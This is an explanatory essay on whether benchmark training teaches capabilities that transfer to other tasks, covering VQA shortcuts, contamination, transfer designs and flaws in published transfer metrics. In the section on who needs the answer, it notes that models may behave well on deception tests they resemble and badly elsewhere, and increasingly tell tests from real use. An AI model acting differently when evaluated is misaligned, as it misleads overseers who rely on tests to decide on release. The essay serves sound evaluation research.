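# Does training on a benchmark teach a capability that carries over to other tasks?

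## What a benchmark is and why transfer from it is in question

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. It consists of a task, a set of examples and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers usually build one to measure a broader ability, such as reasoning or writing software. When a model's score rises after training, they often report that the model has gained that ability. This claim is right only if the training also helps on other tasks that require the same ability. Researchers call this effect transfer, meaning a change in performance on one task that results from training on another.

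### An example: questions about pictures

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) asked for a system that takes an image and a free-form question about it and answers in ordinary language. This is a task, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs described in words. The description leaves a lot open, such as what counts as a correct answer, so researchers also collect examples.

The examples form a dataset, a finite set that represents the task. Agrawal and colleagues took 204,721 photographs and paid online workers to write three questions about each. They asked for questions that any person could easily answer while looking at the picture but that would stump a "smart robot". Other workers then supplied ten answers per question. A dataset can be accurate and still represent its task badly. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, imagines an image-description dataset that contains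 only pictures of giraffes, each with a correct description. Such a dataset would exemplify giraffe description and little else.

A dataset becomes a benchmark when it is given a scoring rule. Under the rule for this dataset, a model's answer earns full marks if at least three workers gave the same answer, and a third of a mark for each worker who gave it if fewer did. In 2015, people scored only 83.3% because they often disagree with each other, and the best model scored 58.2%.

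"Capability" is harder to define, but the term covers abilities, such as counting or drawing inferences, that several tasks seem to require. "How many bikes are there?" calls for finding objects and counting them, while "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" calls for common sense. Counting would also help with a seating plan or a page of names, which is why anyone would want a model to learn it from photographs of bikes. But nobody observes a capability directly. Psychologists have the same problem with personality, and they use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for language models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers often report benchmark scores as if they were capabilities. *Establishing Construct Validity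 in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) links this habit to everyday talk about people, where it is natural to call someone a sharp reasoner.

Results on questions about pictures give good reason for caution in reading benchmark scores. Agrawal and colleagues trained a version of their best model on the questions alone, and it scored 50.4%, against 57.8% for the version that also had the images. People who answered without seeing the picture scored 40.8%, on a slightly different part of the test data. The model had presumably learned which answers tend to go with which questions. For example, "2" is the right answer to about a quarter of the questions that ask for a number. On questions beginning "How many", a model with the picture scored 40%, a model without it 44%, and people who could see the picture 86%. Since having the picture did not raise the score, the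 models probably got their correct answers some other way than by counting.

Such a regularity is a shortcut that yields right answers without the capability the task is supposed to need. Schlangen (2019) reports in *Language Tasks and Language Games* that other researchers built a less biased version of the dataset in 2017.

### Training, testing and the starting model

A training algorithm adjusts a model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, so that its outputs on a set of examples come closer to the desired ones. A model could in principle do well on those examples by memorising them, so researchers divide a dataset in two. They train the model on the training set and score it on the test set, which they hold out of training. Agrawal and colleagues used 123,287 photographs for training and for checking design choices, and 81,434 for testing. They also kept the results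 on one part of the test set private. A model that did much better on the public part than on the private one would look suspicious.

Holding out examples guards against memorisation but not against shortcuts, because test questions written by the same workers under the same instructions have the same regularities as the training questions. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls success on such a test set local generalisation, meaning that the model can handle new points from the distribution it was trained on. For a more demanding test, researchers can hold out whole datasets, tasks or environments. The protection against memorisation fails if test items or near copies of them get into the training data. This is called contamination, and it means the score may reflect recall.

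*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build today's general models in stages. They first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a narrower set of data, such as a large body of radiological images. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce answers that someone has supplied.

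In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the good ones so that similar answers become more likely. Sometimes people judge the answers. For mathematics and code, a program can often check them, which lets developers train on a very large number of problems.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on picture questions and its score on them rises from 60% to 75%. Picture questions are the source task, the one the model trained on. The model before this training is the starting model, the baseline for measuring gains. To find out whether the model has learned to count, a tester needs a target task, another task on which to look for the effect, such as counting cells in microscope images. The tester gives this task to both models and compares their scores. An improvement caused by the training is called transfer, and a decline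 caused by it is called negative transfer. Researchers who try many pairs of tasks often arrange the results in a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each source task, a column for each target task and the change in score in each cell.

The 15 points gained on the picture questions themselves settle nothing about the cells.

### The contrast with intelligence tests

Many benchmark questions are short, scored and quick for a person to answer, like items from an intelligence test. Schlangen argues in his 2020 paper that this resemblance is misleading, because in the research he describes the benchmark supplies both the training material and the test. A person who takes an intelligence test has learned to read, reason and count elsewhere, over years and for other purposes, and the test samples those abilities. Schlangen compares training on the benchmark to a school preparing its pupils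 specifically for an exam, which people would normally think spoils the exam.

With an intelligence test, we can ask how far a person possesses a capability. Schlangen says that with a benchmark of this kind, we have to ask instead how far a given algorithm can learn the capability from a given dataset. A high score shows that the algorithm can learn this dataset and that the dataset contains the information needed to answer its own questions. Extending that conclusion to the task, and from the task to the capability, requires evidence from other datasets and other tasks.

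Chollet makes a related argument about chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and would probably have learned other things well too. This inference depends on how people acquire skills. A machine may acquire them differently, since its developers can give it almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence tests rest on the assumption that people do not practise for them, but developers know the tasks in advance. Chollet gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in such tests. In his view, the programmer had solved the puzzles, and the program carried out the solution.

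Schlangen adds that people may be able to do a task only if they have the capability, because they would never notice the statistical patterns in thousands of answers. A learning algorithm can detect those patterns. So for the picture questions, the judgement "you need to be able to count to do this" can be correct about every person who takes the test but wrong about a model.

Narrow training can still be useful. Chollet grants that performance on a specific task is the right measure for a system built only to do that task. A company that wants a model to sort photographs of its own products doesn't need the model to be good at anything else. The problem arises when someone uses the score to support a broader claim.

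### From one model per dataset to general models

The practice Schlangen was writing about has since changed a great deal. Researchers used to train a separate model for each task. They then began fine-tuning a pre-trained model separately for each task, and later moved to general models that attempt almost any task a user describes in words. *LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) traces this development.

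Benchmarks also came to cover more tasks. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, came out in 2018, and its creators thought the methods of the time could not solve it. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that models reached the top of GLUE's scale within a year, and that models with better-than-human scores on benchmarks still failed on simple challenge examples. Chollet had already objected that adding tasks does not turn a test of skills into a test of abilities if developers know all the tasks beforehand and can prepare for each.

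The problem remains for general models, which learn from an enormous range of material before they are tested on a benchmark. Such a model is fairly comparable to the person who learned elsewhere if its developers left the benchmark's task out of the training, but outsiders can seldom tell whether they did. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, explain that the designer of a test used to specify the training set too, whereas now the developers choose the training data, often without releasing it, and somebody else writes the test. They looked at the leading models of 30 developers and found that only nine developers had published enough for others to judge how much test data the training data contained. One of their examples is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none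 of the more recent ones.

Developers can train a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains without using any of the benchmark's own questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much this matters. They tested 56 base models (models fresh from pre-training) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of world knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this, the newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

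A further experiment with two other benchmarks makes memorised test answers an unlikely explanation. Newer models had no apparent advantage on these benchmarks in their usual format, but an advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. The newer models seem to have had more practice at answering multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating, and it could well be useful. However, their experiment equalises preparation for the benchmark and does not test whether the earlier practice had made the newer models better at anything else, which would require separate target tasks.

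The issue has probably grown since then. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from training after the first stage, including RL on mathematics and code, which are also common benchmark subjects. A general model rewarded for solving thousands of contest problems is, on such problems, in roughly the same position as the old single-task model, except that it is trained on many tasks at once. Schlangen (2024) frames the question as whether a model interpolates between similar training examples or really generalises.

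### Who needs the answer

To know what kind of progress they are making, researchers need to know whether what a model learns from a benchmark carries over to other tasks. In 2020 Schlangen saw much more work on better models and datasets than on whether success at one task implies success at others. Agrawal and colleagues hoped that work on answering questions about images would push the field towards general AI. Higher scores are progress towards that goal only to the extent that the learning carries over.

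For people choosing a model, the question is more practical, because the work they want done is rarely on the benchmark. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, asks whether one would prefer a weaker student who prepared well for the exam or a better student who prepared less. For someone choosing a model, the answer depends on how closely their work resembles the benchmark.

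Whether training carries over to other situations matters even more for safety tests. Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards if a model's dangerous capabilities pass a set threshold, and xAI has tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Other tests look at behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users in an invented scenario. A model trained on scenarios much like those in the test may behave well there and badly elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. People who use such results to decide whether to release a model need to know how it behaves in situations it wasn't trained on.

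## Stating a claim of transfer: what must be true for learning to carry over

A higher score on questions about pictures is evidence that a model has learned to count, but only if several assumptions about the dataset, the task and the model hold. Schlangen sets out these assumptions as an argument that researchers usually leave unstated. Each assumption can fail on its own, so a tester needs to check them separately.

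### From the dataset to the capability

The first assumption behind a claim of transfer is that the dataset represents the task. A task description uses terms it doesn't define, such as "translation". To collect examples, researchers have to turn the description into instructions that workers can follow. If the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another, researchers might ask workers whether sentence B could normally describe the same situation as sentence A. That is looser than logical implication, so the dataset may differ from the task its creators intended.

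This assumption fails if many of the recorded answers are wrong, or if the examples cover only a small part of the task, as in the dataset of giraffe pictures. Standard methods exist for checking the answers, but whether the examples cover enough of the task remains open to argument. If a model scores well without information the task should require, such as the picture, that is another sign that the dataset represents the task badly.

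The next assumption is that the task requires the capability. In Schlangen's version, doing a task T well requires a set of capabilities C_T. If these all belong to C_L, the capabilities of a competent language user, then a model that has them is a step towards a model of language competence. This argument fails if a model can do the task without the capability.

A claim of transfer is more useful if it names the capability precisely. For example, the claim "this task requires working out the grammatical structure of a sentence" could be false, and it suggests looking for improvement on other tasks that require the same ability. "This task requires the ability to do this task" is true by definition, so nothing follows from it about other tasks.

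Researchers often disagree about what a task requires. For *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology how clearly and consistently their field defines eight common tasks. No task got the top rating of 6 from everyone, and the ratings for sentiment analysis ranged from 2 to 6. The researchers also read the papers that introduced popular benchmarks. According to these papers, one summarisation benchmark tests whether models can produce new wording and handle different subject areas, while another tests knowledge from outside the benchmark. Subramonian and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Schlangen's, for assuming that people generally understand a task in the same way. If they don't, two people testing whether "summarisation" transfers may choose quite different target tasks.

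### How a shortcut breaks the argument

The 2015 picture questions contained many shortcuts besides the popular answer "2". Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is". These shortcuts arose partly because the workers who wrote the questions were looking at the picture, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when they could see one. A model that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the picture, would score 87% on those questions.

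Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, found similar problems in Visual7W, a dataset in which each question comes with four possible answers. A model that received only the answer options scored 52.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The full model, which also received the question and the picture, scored 67.1%, higher than any earlier published result. On the roughly 5,000 counting questions, it scored 56% with the picture and 55% without it. On questions about what someone was doing, the picture raised the score from 63% to 77%. The model was therefore using the pictures to recognise actions but hardly using them to count, a difference that the overall score does not show.

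Goyal and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts by pairing pictures. They showed workers a question with 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture must get at least one answer in each pair wrong. Three existing models, trained on the old dataset, scored six to seven points lower on the new one, with the best falling from 60.4% to 54.2%. One model gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs and got both right in 13.5%. After training on the paired data, it gave identical answers in 49.4% of the pairs and got both right in 17.7%. Scores may have fallen partly because the paired pictures look alike, which would make them harder to tell apart even for a model that relied on them.

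Schlangen notes that a model that succeeds without the picture first of all shows a fault in the dataset. A better dataset may fix this, but some shortcuts come from regularities in the world. For 22% of the questions, the workers could find no suitable second picture, partly because some answers hardly ever vary. Almost any photograph of a banana, for example, shows a yellow one. If a model can answer nearly every question of some kind from such facts, the task itself doesn't require the ability to use the picture, even when the photographs are a fair sample.

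### What the trained model has to retain

Even if the dataset is good and the task requires counting, training must still give the model knowledge it can use on other tasks. Schlangen calls this transferability and points out that it is a property of models, not tasks. Two models can get the same score on the same questions, one by locating objects and counting them, the other by learning which numbers are common answers. Only the first has learned anything that would help with a seating plan. So the claim that a benchmark teaches counting is incomplete unless it includes which model learned from it and how.

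The knowledge must also be in the model, not just in the minds of its builders. Researchers may learn from a benchmark that a certain design is good for counting and usefully apply it in their next system, but that doesn't mean the model they trained can count anything new. Schlangen distinguishes two predictions about a second dataset for the same task. The weaker is that the same learning algorithm will do well if researchers train it afresh on the second dataset. The stronger, and the only one about transfer, is that the model trained on the first dataset will do well on the second without further training.

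Jabri and colleagues tested transfer in two ways. In one test, they trained a model on the 2015 picture questions and tested it on Visual7W, which takes its photographs from the same collection. On questions beginning "How", which include the counting questions, it scored 29.1%, not much better than guessing. The same kind of model trained on Visual7W scored 56.4%. In the other test, they trained a model on the 2015 questions and then on Visual7W. It scored 56.7%, so the earlier training added almost nothing. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote the wrong options for each question in Visual7W, while the other dataset drew them at random from a fixed set. Still, very little carried over, even though both datasets ask for the same thing about the same sort of picture.

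A model may also learn only the part of a capability that its training task uses. In a longer version of the argument, Schlangen asks whether a task is exhaustive, meaning that it brings out every part of a capability. If answering questions about pictures is exhaustive for counting, a model of counting built for that task will work for any other. If not, the model can count only as picture questions require, which mostly means counting small numbers of fairly large objects. He also asks whether the capabilities a task uses are separable from the rest. If they aren't, training may fit them to that task in a way that harms performance on others, which would appear as negative transfer. Schlangen knows of no theory of how language competence divides into parts that a model could learn one at a time.

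Two conditions that Schlangen doesn't include also matter in practice. One is that the learned skill must not be tied to the format of the source task. Agrawal and colleagues' best model picked its answer from the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. If "137" isn't among them, such a model can't report 137 sheep, however well it has located them. General models can write any number, but format still affects them, as researchers found when they rewrote other benchmarks in the style of MMLU.

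The other condition is that the target task must prompt the model to use the skill. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent capabilities, which the right prompt or intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. They measured how a larger language model's internal activity changes when it reasons step by step, and added a corresponding change to the activity of a smaller model, Qwen1.5-7B. The smaller model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. The model presumably already had much of the required ability but wasn't using it.

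A poor result on a target task may mean that the model learned the skill but didn't apply it, which a tester can investigate by trying several prompts. A good result with a single prompt is also weak evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues say a model has a capability only if its average score over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. But a skill that the model doesn't use is no help to someone who needs it to do a job without special prompting.

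### What it means for two tasks to share a capability

A tester choosing a target task needs a reason to think it requires the same capability as the source task. A theory of the capability can provide one. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* recommends defining a capability by its network of relations to tasks and to other capabilities. Its example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human mental abilities. In this theory, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving logical syllogisms and planning several steps ahead, and people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. A tester can use the theory to say before the experiment which tasks a model should improve on. The theory also gives the tester a reason not to test only sequences and call the result "reasoning".

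The weakness is that this theory describes people. The paper grants that reasoning may relate to other capabilities differently in a language model, but it still recommends starting from the human theory because readers will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. That seems a reasonable way to choose target tasks, but it is a risky basis for expecting transfer, since people had to count to answer the picture questions and models did not.

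Scores may also give a reason to think that two tasks require the same capability. If the tasks do, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and scores on both should be less closely related to scores on tasks that require something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* calls these two requirements convergent and discriminant validity. Checking them requires results from many models but no theory of the mind. However, a larger model trained on more data may be better at nearly everything, so scores can rise together even when the tasks have little in common. A correlation across models also doesn't show what happens to a single model when a developer trains it on one of the tasks.

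The two approaches work best together, with researchers using a theory to propose the shared capability and scores to check the relations the theory predicts. Some philosophers of psychology also require that the capability really exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores. This is hard to establish for language models. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. They can still claim transfer without identifying such a mechanism, as long as they specify the tasks on which the training should help.

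### How far the learning should carry

The psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice at one kind of careful observation improves observation in general, as schools of the time assumed. Five people practised marking every word that contained both an "e" and an "s". Before and after this practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of capitals.

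The participants' speed improved more widely than their accuracy. The most notable gains in accuracy were on words containing "s" and "p" and words containing "e" and "r", in tests that each shared a letter and a page layout with the training. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed the gains to these "identical elements", the parts that the practised and tested activities share. Another participant practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, became 30% faster and made half as many errors. On other parts of speech, they became only 3% faster, and their errors rose from 15 to 50.

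Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough. Repeating a test also helps by itself, as eight people who had no practice between the two tests were 5% to 14% faster the second time. Any two tasks have something in common, so after a success it is always possible to find an identical element that explains it. The idea of identical elements can therefore be used to predict transfer only if the tester lists the shared elements beforehand.

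For a model trained on picture questions, the elements would include the type of picture, the wording of the questions, the form of the answers and, if all went well, the operation of counting. Target tasks can then be put in order by how many of these change:

- **New items from the same dataset.** The pictures and questions are new, but they come from the same source and keep its regularities.
- **A new dataset for the same task.** Other people have collected the examples in another way, so shortcuts due to the original collection may no longer work.
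- **Another task that requires the same capability.** The model has to do something different with the number of objects, or give its answer in another form.
- **Another field.** The subject matter changes as well, and with it much of the other knowledge that the model needs.

The order is only rough, because a new dataset of blurred night-time photographs could be harder for the model than a new task with familiar pictures.

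Chollet has a similar scale, in which local generalisation corresponds to new items from the same dataset. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee. An example would be a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Since developers can prepare a model for tasks they know, the strictest test uses situations that neither the model nor its developer has encountered.

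Chollet argues that skill at a task is different from the ability to acquire skills. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had.

A claim of transfer can mean that the model does better on the target task immediately, or that it learns the target task from fewer examples than it would have needed without the training. Either can be true without the other. A model that learned to locate objects by training on questions about pictures might fail at first on a new kind of image, then need only 50 examples to learn the task when the model before that training would need 5,000. Whoever makes the claim has to specify which of these the tester should measure.

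### An example: has the model learned to count?

"This model learned to count" is too vague to test. A more precise claim is that training on picture questions made the model more accurate than the starting model at using the image to work out how many objects of a given kind are present. This claim leads to a prediction at each distance from the training questions.

| Distance | Target task | Prediction | Result that would refute the claim at this distance |
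|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Unseen "How many" questions from the same dataset | The score rises, and the model needs the picture to achieve the rise | A model trained without pictures improves just as much |
| New dataset, same task | Pairs of similar pictures for which the same question has different numbers as answers | The model gets both pictures right in more pairs than before | It mostly gives the same number for both pictures, and gets no more pairs right |
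| Another task | Choosing, from four pictures, the one with exactly six cups | It chooses correctly more often than the starting model | No improvement, although the model recognises cups and follows the instruction |
| Another field | Counting cells in microscope images | Its counts are closer to the true number than the starting model's | No improvement, although the model can pick out single cells |

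The conditions in the last two rows are needed because a target task requires more than counting. If a model can't tell a cell from a speck of dirt, learning to count won't help it, and its failure isn't evidence of whether it learned to count. The tester can check whether the model recognizes cells by first asking about images with one cell or none. For the cups, the tester can ask whether a picture contains any, and check the instruction with pictures of one cup and two.

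A failure with microscope images would refute the claim that the model had learned to count in general. The model might still have learned to count everyday objects in photographs, which might be all the developer needs. If the model fails on the paired pictures, even this narrower claim is doubtful. The models from 2015 and 2016 already failed with new items, so there was no need to test them on microscope images.

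Agrawal and colleagues also found that their best model did especially badly when the right answer was a larger number, such as 6 or 10. A model that has learned to favour common answers would show this pattern, but so would one that counts with occasional errors. The paired pictures separate the two explanations better, since a model that counts with occasional errors should still usually give a higher number for a picture with ten sheep than for a similar one with four. The tester should write down the claim and the results that would refute it before running any of these tests, because otherwise it is easy to narrow the claim afterwards to fit the results.

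## Designing the test and computing how much transferred

After writing down the claim and choosing the target tasks, a tester still has to decide which models to train, what to compare them with, and how to calculate transfer from the scores. These choices can change the result considerably. In one published experiment, the calculated transfer for the same model is 84% or 15%, depending on whether the calculation includes one of the target benchmarks.

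### Three designs and the question each one answers

The simplest design is to train a model on the source task and test whether it does better on the target task with no further training. In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) used this design with 13 visual perception tasks, including counting and judging which of two points is closer to the camera. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts pictures and text, on one task at a time and tested every fine-tuned model on all 13 tasks, producing a transfer matrix for each size.

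Comparing the trained model with the starting model shows the overall effect of training, but not which part of the training helped. Sachdeva and colleagues deliberately matched the answer formats in their training data to the benchmark's. A model fine-tuned on counting therefore practised the benchmark's answer style too, which alone might raise its score on other tasks. A tester can check this by fine-tuning a control model on the same number of examples in the same format, using examples that don't require the capability. If the control improves as much on those tasks, the capability doesn't explain the gain.

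Another design adds training on the target task to test whether training on the source makes the target easier to learn. One model trains on the source and then on the target, while a control trains only on the target. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, most earlier work on how visual tasks relate to each other used this design. In the best-known example, Taskonomy, researchers trained a network's image encoder on one task, then trained a small additional part to do another task using that encoder. Jabri and colleagues also used this design and found that training on one set of questions about pictures added almost nothing to training on another.

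The result depends on how much target training both models receive. Suppose the model with source training scores 70% after 50 target examples and the control scores 55%, but after 5,000 examples they score 85% and 84%. The tester should therefore report scores at several amounts of target data, or the number of examples each model needs to reach a given score. The control should get the same target examples and equally careful tuning. Preferably, it should also have had an equal amount of earlier training on something unrelated, because otherwise the benefit might come from more training of any kind. Training on the target can also hide negative transfer by repairing what training on the source damaged.

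Testers who can't afford to train models can compare ones that other people have released. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares many open models trained by RL with the models they started from, both in subjects that the training data covered and in subjects it didn't. This design shows whether models with a certain kind of training tend to do better on other tasks. It covers far more models than one group could train, but the models differ in many ways, such as size, data and training method.

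The target tasks may also not have been held out from training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 released models for transfer from mathematics to other subjects. General-Reasoner had one of the highest results, but its training data included chemistry and business as well as mathematics, so its improvement outside mathematics can't be credited to mathematics alone. Both groups of researchers therefore also trained models themselves on restricted data.

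A still weaker version leaves out the starting models and only checks whether scores on two benchmarks rise together. This doesn't show the effect of training on either benchmark.

### Why the benchmark's own test set is not a transfer test

New items from the same dataset are the shortest of the distances over which learning might carry, and a benchmark's own test set contains nothing else. The distance may be even shorter than it looks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model by RL on a benchmark's training set and another copy directly on the test set, then gave both copies the test. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

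gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) ÷ score after training on the test set

A version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights started at 68.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and reached 74.0% whether it was trained on the training set or the test set. On the easier problems of GSM8K, it started at 88.4% and reached 91.7% after training on the training set and 91.9% after training on the test set. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap between the two trained scores, as a percentage of the score after training on the test set, stayed between −0.8% and 1.1%. The gap was much larger with SFT. The same model scored 42.0% on MATH after SFT on worked solutions to the training problems and 64.2% after SFT on the test problems, a gap of 35%.

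Chen and colleagues conclude that these test sets no longer distinguish models that generalise from models that match patterns. The difference between RL and SFT suggests another explanation for the small gap. SFT gives the model answers it can memorise, whereas RL only rewards answers the model has found itself, so having seen the test questions may help it little. The gap would then be partly due to RL rather than to a fault in the benchmarks. Either way, a model trained by RL that does well on unseen questions from the same benchmark has passed a test hardly more demanding than its training material.

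Chen and colleagues also tried larger distances. From about 45,000 mathematics problems, they chose 2,000 that a text-comparison program rated as close together in meaning. They trained models on these and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each further from the training problems than the one before. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set, then 6.5, 5 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the furthest. A smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the nearest set to a loss of 3.75 on the furthest. A loss of 3.75 points is only three problems out of 80, so the losses are weak evidence, but the steady decline in both models is more convincing.

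Another of their tests lacks the comparison needed to support a claim about training. They rewrote problems so that an unusual rule applied, such as a changed order of arithmetic operations. After RL on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, which shows that it often ignored the new rule. But they give no score for the starting model on the rewritten problems, so we can't tell whether training made the model better or worse at following new rules, or had no effect.

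### Raw gain and average held-out gain

In the formulas that follow, b is the starting model's score on a task and a is its score after training on the source task. The raw gain is

raw gain = a − b

and is measured in percentage points. The average held-out gain is the mean of the raw gains over all the target tasks that the tester kept out of training:

average held-out gain = sum of (a − b) over the target tasks ÷ number of target tasks

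The average is easy to understand, but it can conceal large differences. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on the easiest mathematics problems averaged 78.6% over five levels of difficulty, and one trained on the hardest averaged 80.1%. On the hardest level they scored 52% and 64%. (The second model had trained on those very problems, which is an example of why the source task should stay out of the average.)

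An average can also depend on a single target. Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL. The other two learned by SFT to reproduce a larger model's solutions, either with its long written-out reasoning ("thinking") or without. Their scores on four benchmarks of other reasoning, in per cent, were:

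| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| *Average gain, in points* | | *+15.2* | *+14.0* | *+20.8* |
| *Average gain without ACPBench* | | *+0.9* | *−0.9* | *+9.5* |

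All three models appear to have gained a lot. Without ACPBench, only the RL model did.

### The Transferability Index

A tester may want to know how large the gains on target tasks are compared with the gain on the source. Huan and colleagues propose the Transferability Index for this. It uses relative gains, so that a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%:

relative gain = (a − b) ÷ b

index = average relative gain on the target tasks ÷ average relative gain on the source tasks × 100

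An index above zero is supposed to indicate positive transfer. The source benchmarks in this experiment were two years of the AIME (an American contest with 30 problems a year), MATH500 (a selection from MATH) and OlympiadBench. The RL model's scores rose from 13.0 to 55.7 and from 9.3 to 38.0 on the two AIME years, from 60.4 to 87.8 on MATH500, and from 27.9 to 33.8 on OlympiadBench. The relative gains are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, with an average of 176%. On other reasoning, the relative gains are 35% for GPQA, 37% for LiveCodeBench, 511% for ACPBench and 7% for HeadQA, with an average of 148%. Dividing 148 by 176 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of 84.

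The same calculation for all three models gives these results:

| | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative gain, mathematics | 157% | 18% | 176% |
| Average relative gain, other reasoning | 135% | 134% | 148% |
| Index, recomputed from the scores | 85.7 | 741.5 | 83.9 |
| Index as printed | 68.6 | 741.5 | 79.6 |
| Index without ACPBench | −0.5 | −24.9 | 15.0 |

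The model trained without thinking gained no more on other reasoning than the model trained with thinking, but it has by far the highest index because it learned so little mathematics. It gained about one problem out of 30 on each year of the AIME. Without those two gains, its index would have been about 5,800. The index rises so steeply when a model learns less of the source task that it shouldn't be used to rank models unless all of them made large and well-established gains on the source. The index is also positive when a model gets worse at both source and target, because the two minus signs cancel.

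ACPBench accounts for most of the effect because its starting score was only 10.7%, so a gain of 54.7 points counts as a gain of 511%. That is 87% of the RL model's total on other reasoning. Without ACPBench, the RL model's index falls to 15, and the index of the model trained with thinking falls to about zero.

Two of the three printed values for other reasoning don't follow from the printed scores. The 68.6 for SFT with thinking is also that model's ACPBench score, which suggests a copying error. The printed values put the RL model ahead of the model trained with thinking, but the recomputed ones put it slightly behind. The scores themselves give better support to Huan and colleagues' broader finding that learning from mathematics carried over better with RL than with SFT, since the RL model did best on three of these four benchmarks.

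They also computed the index for tasks that need little reasoning. Those printed values (−41.2, −250.2 and 29.3) do follow from the scores, apart from rounding. But the RL model's 29.3 is again due mostly to one low starting score, on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

### The Perfection Gap Factor

Sachdeva and colleagues compare a gain with the room that was left for improvement. With u for the best possible score on the target task,

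Perfection Gap Factor = (a − b) ÷ (u − b)

The denominator includes a tiny constant so that it is never exactly zero. Suppose the best possible score on each of two tasks is 95%. A model that goes from 90% to 93% on one task has closed 3 of the 5 remaining points, so the factor is 0.60. A model that goes from 40% to 50% on the other has closed 10 of 55, so the factor is 0.18. Giving the smaller raw gain the larger factor is reasonable if the last few points are the hardest to gain, which is often, but not always, true.

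The factor has no lower bound, although Sachdeva and colleagues describe it as bounded. It can't exceed 1 as long as no model beats the supposed best score. In their third example, a model falls from 98% to 97% on a task with a ceiling of 99%. They print a factor of −0.50, but the formula gives −1 ÷ 1, or −1. (A ceiling of 100% would give −0.50.) If the same model fell to 50%, the factor would be −48, and that one result would outweigh all the gains in its row of the transfer matrix. Score gains and losses of equal size also don't cancel. Going from 90% to 93% with a ceiling of 95% gives 0.60, and going back gives −1.50.

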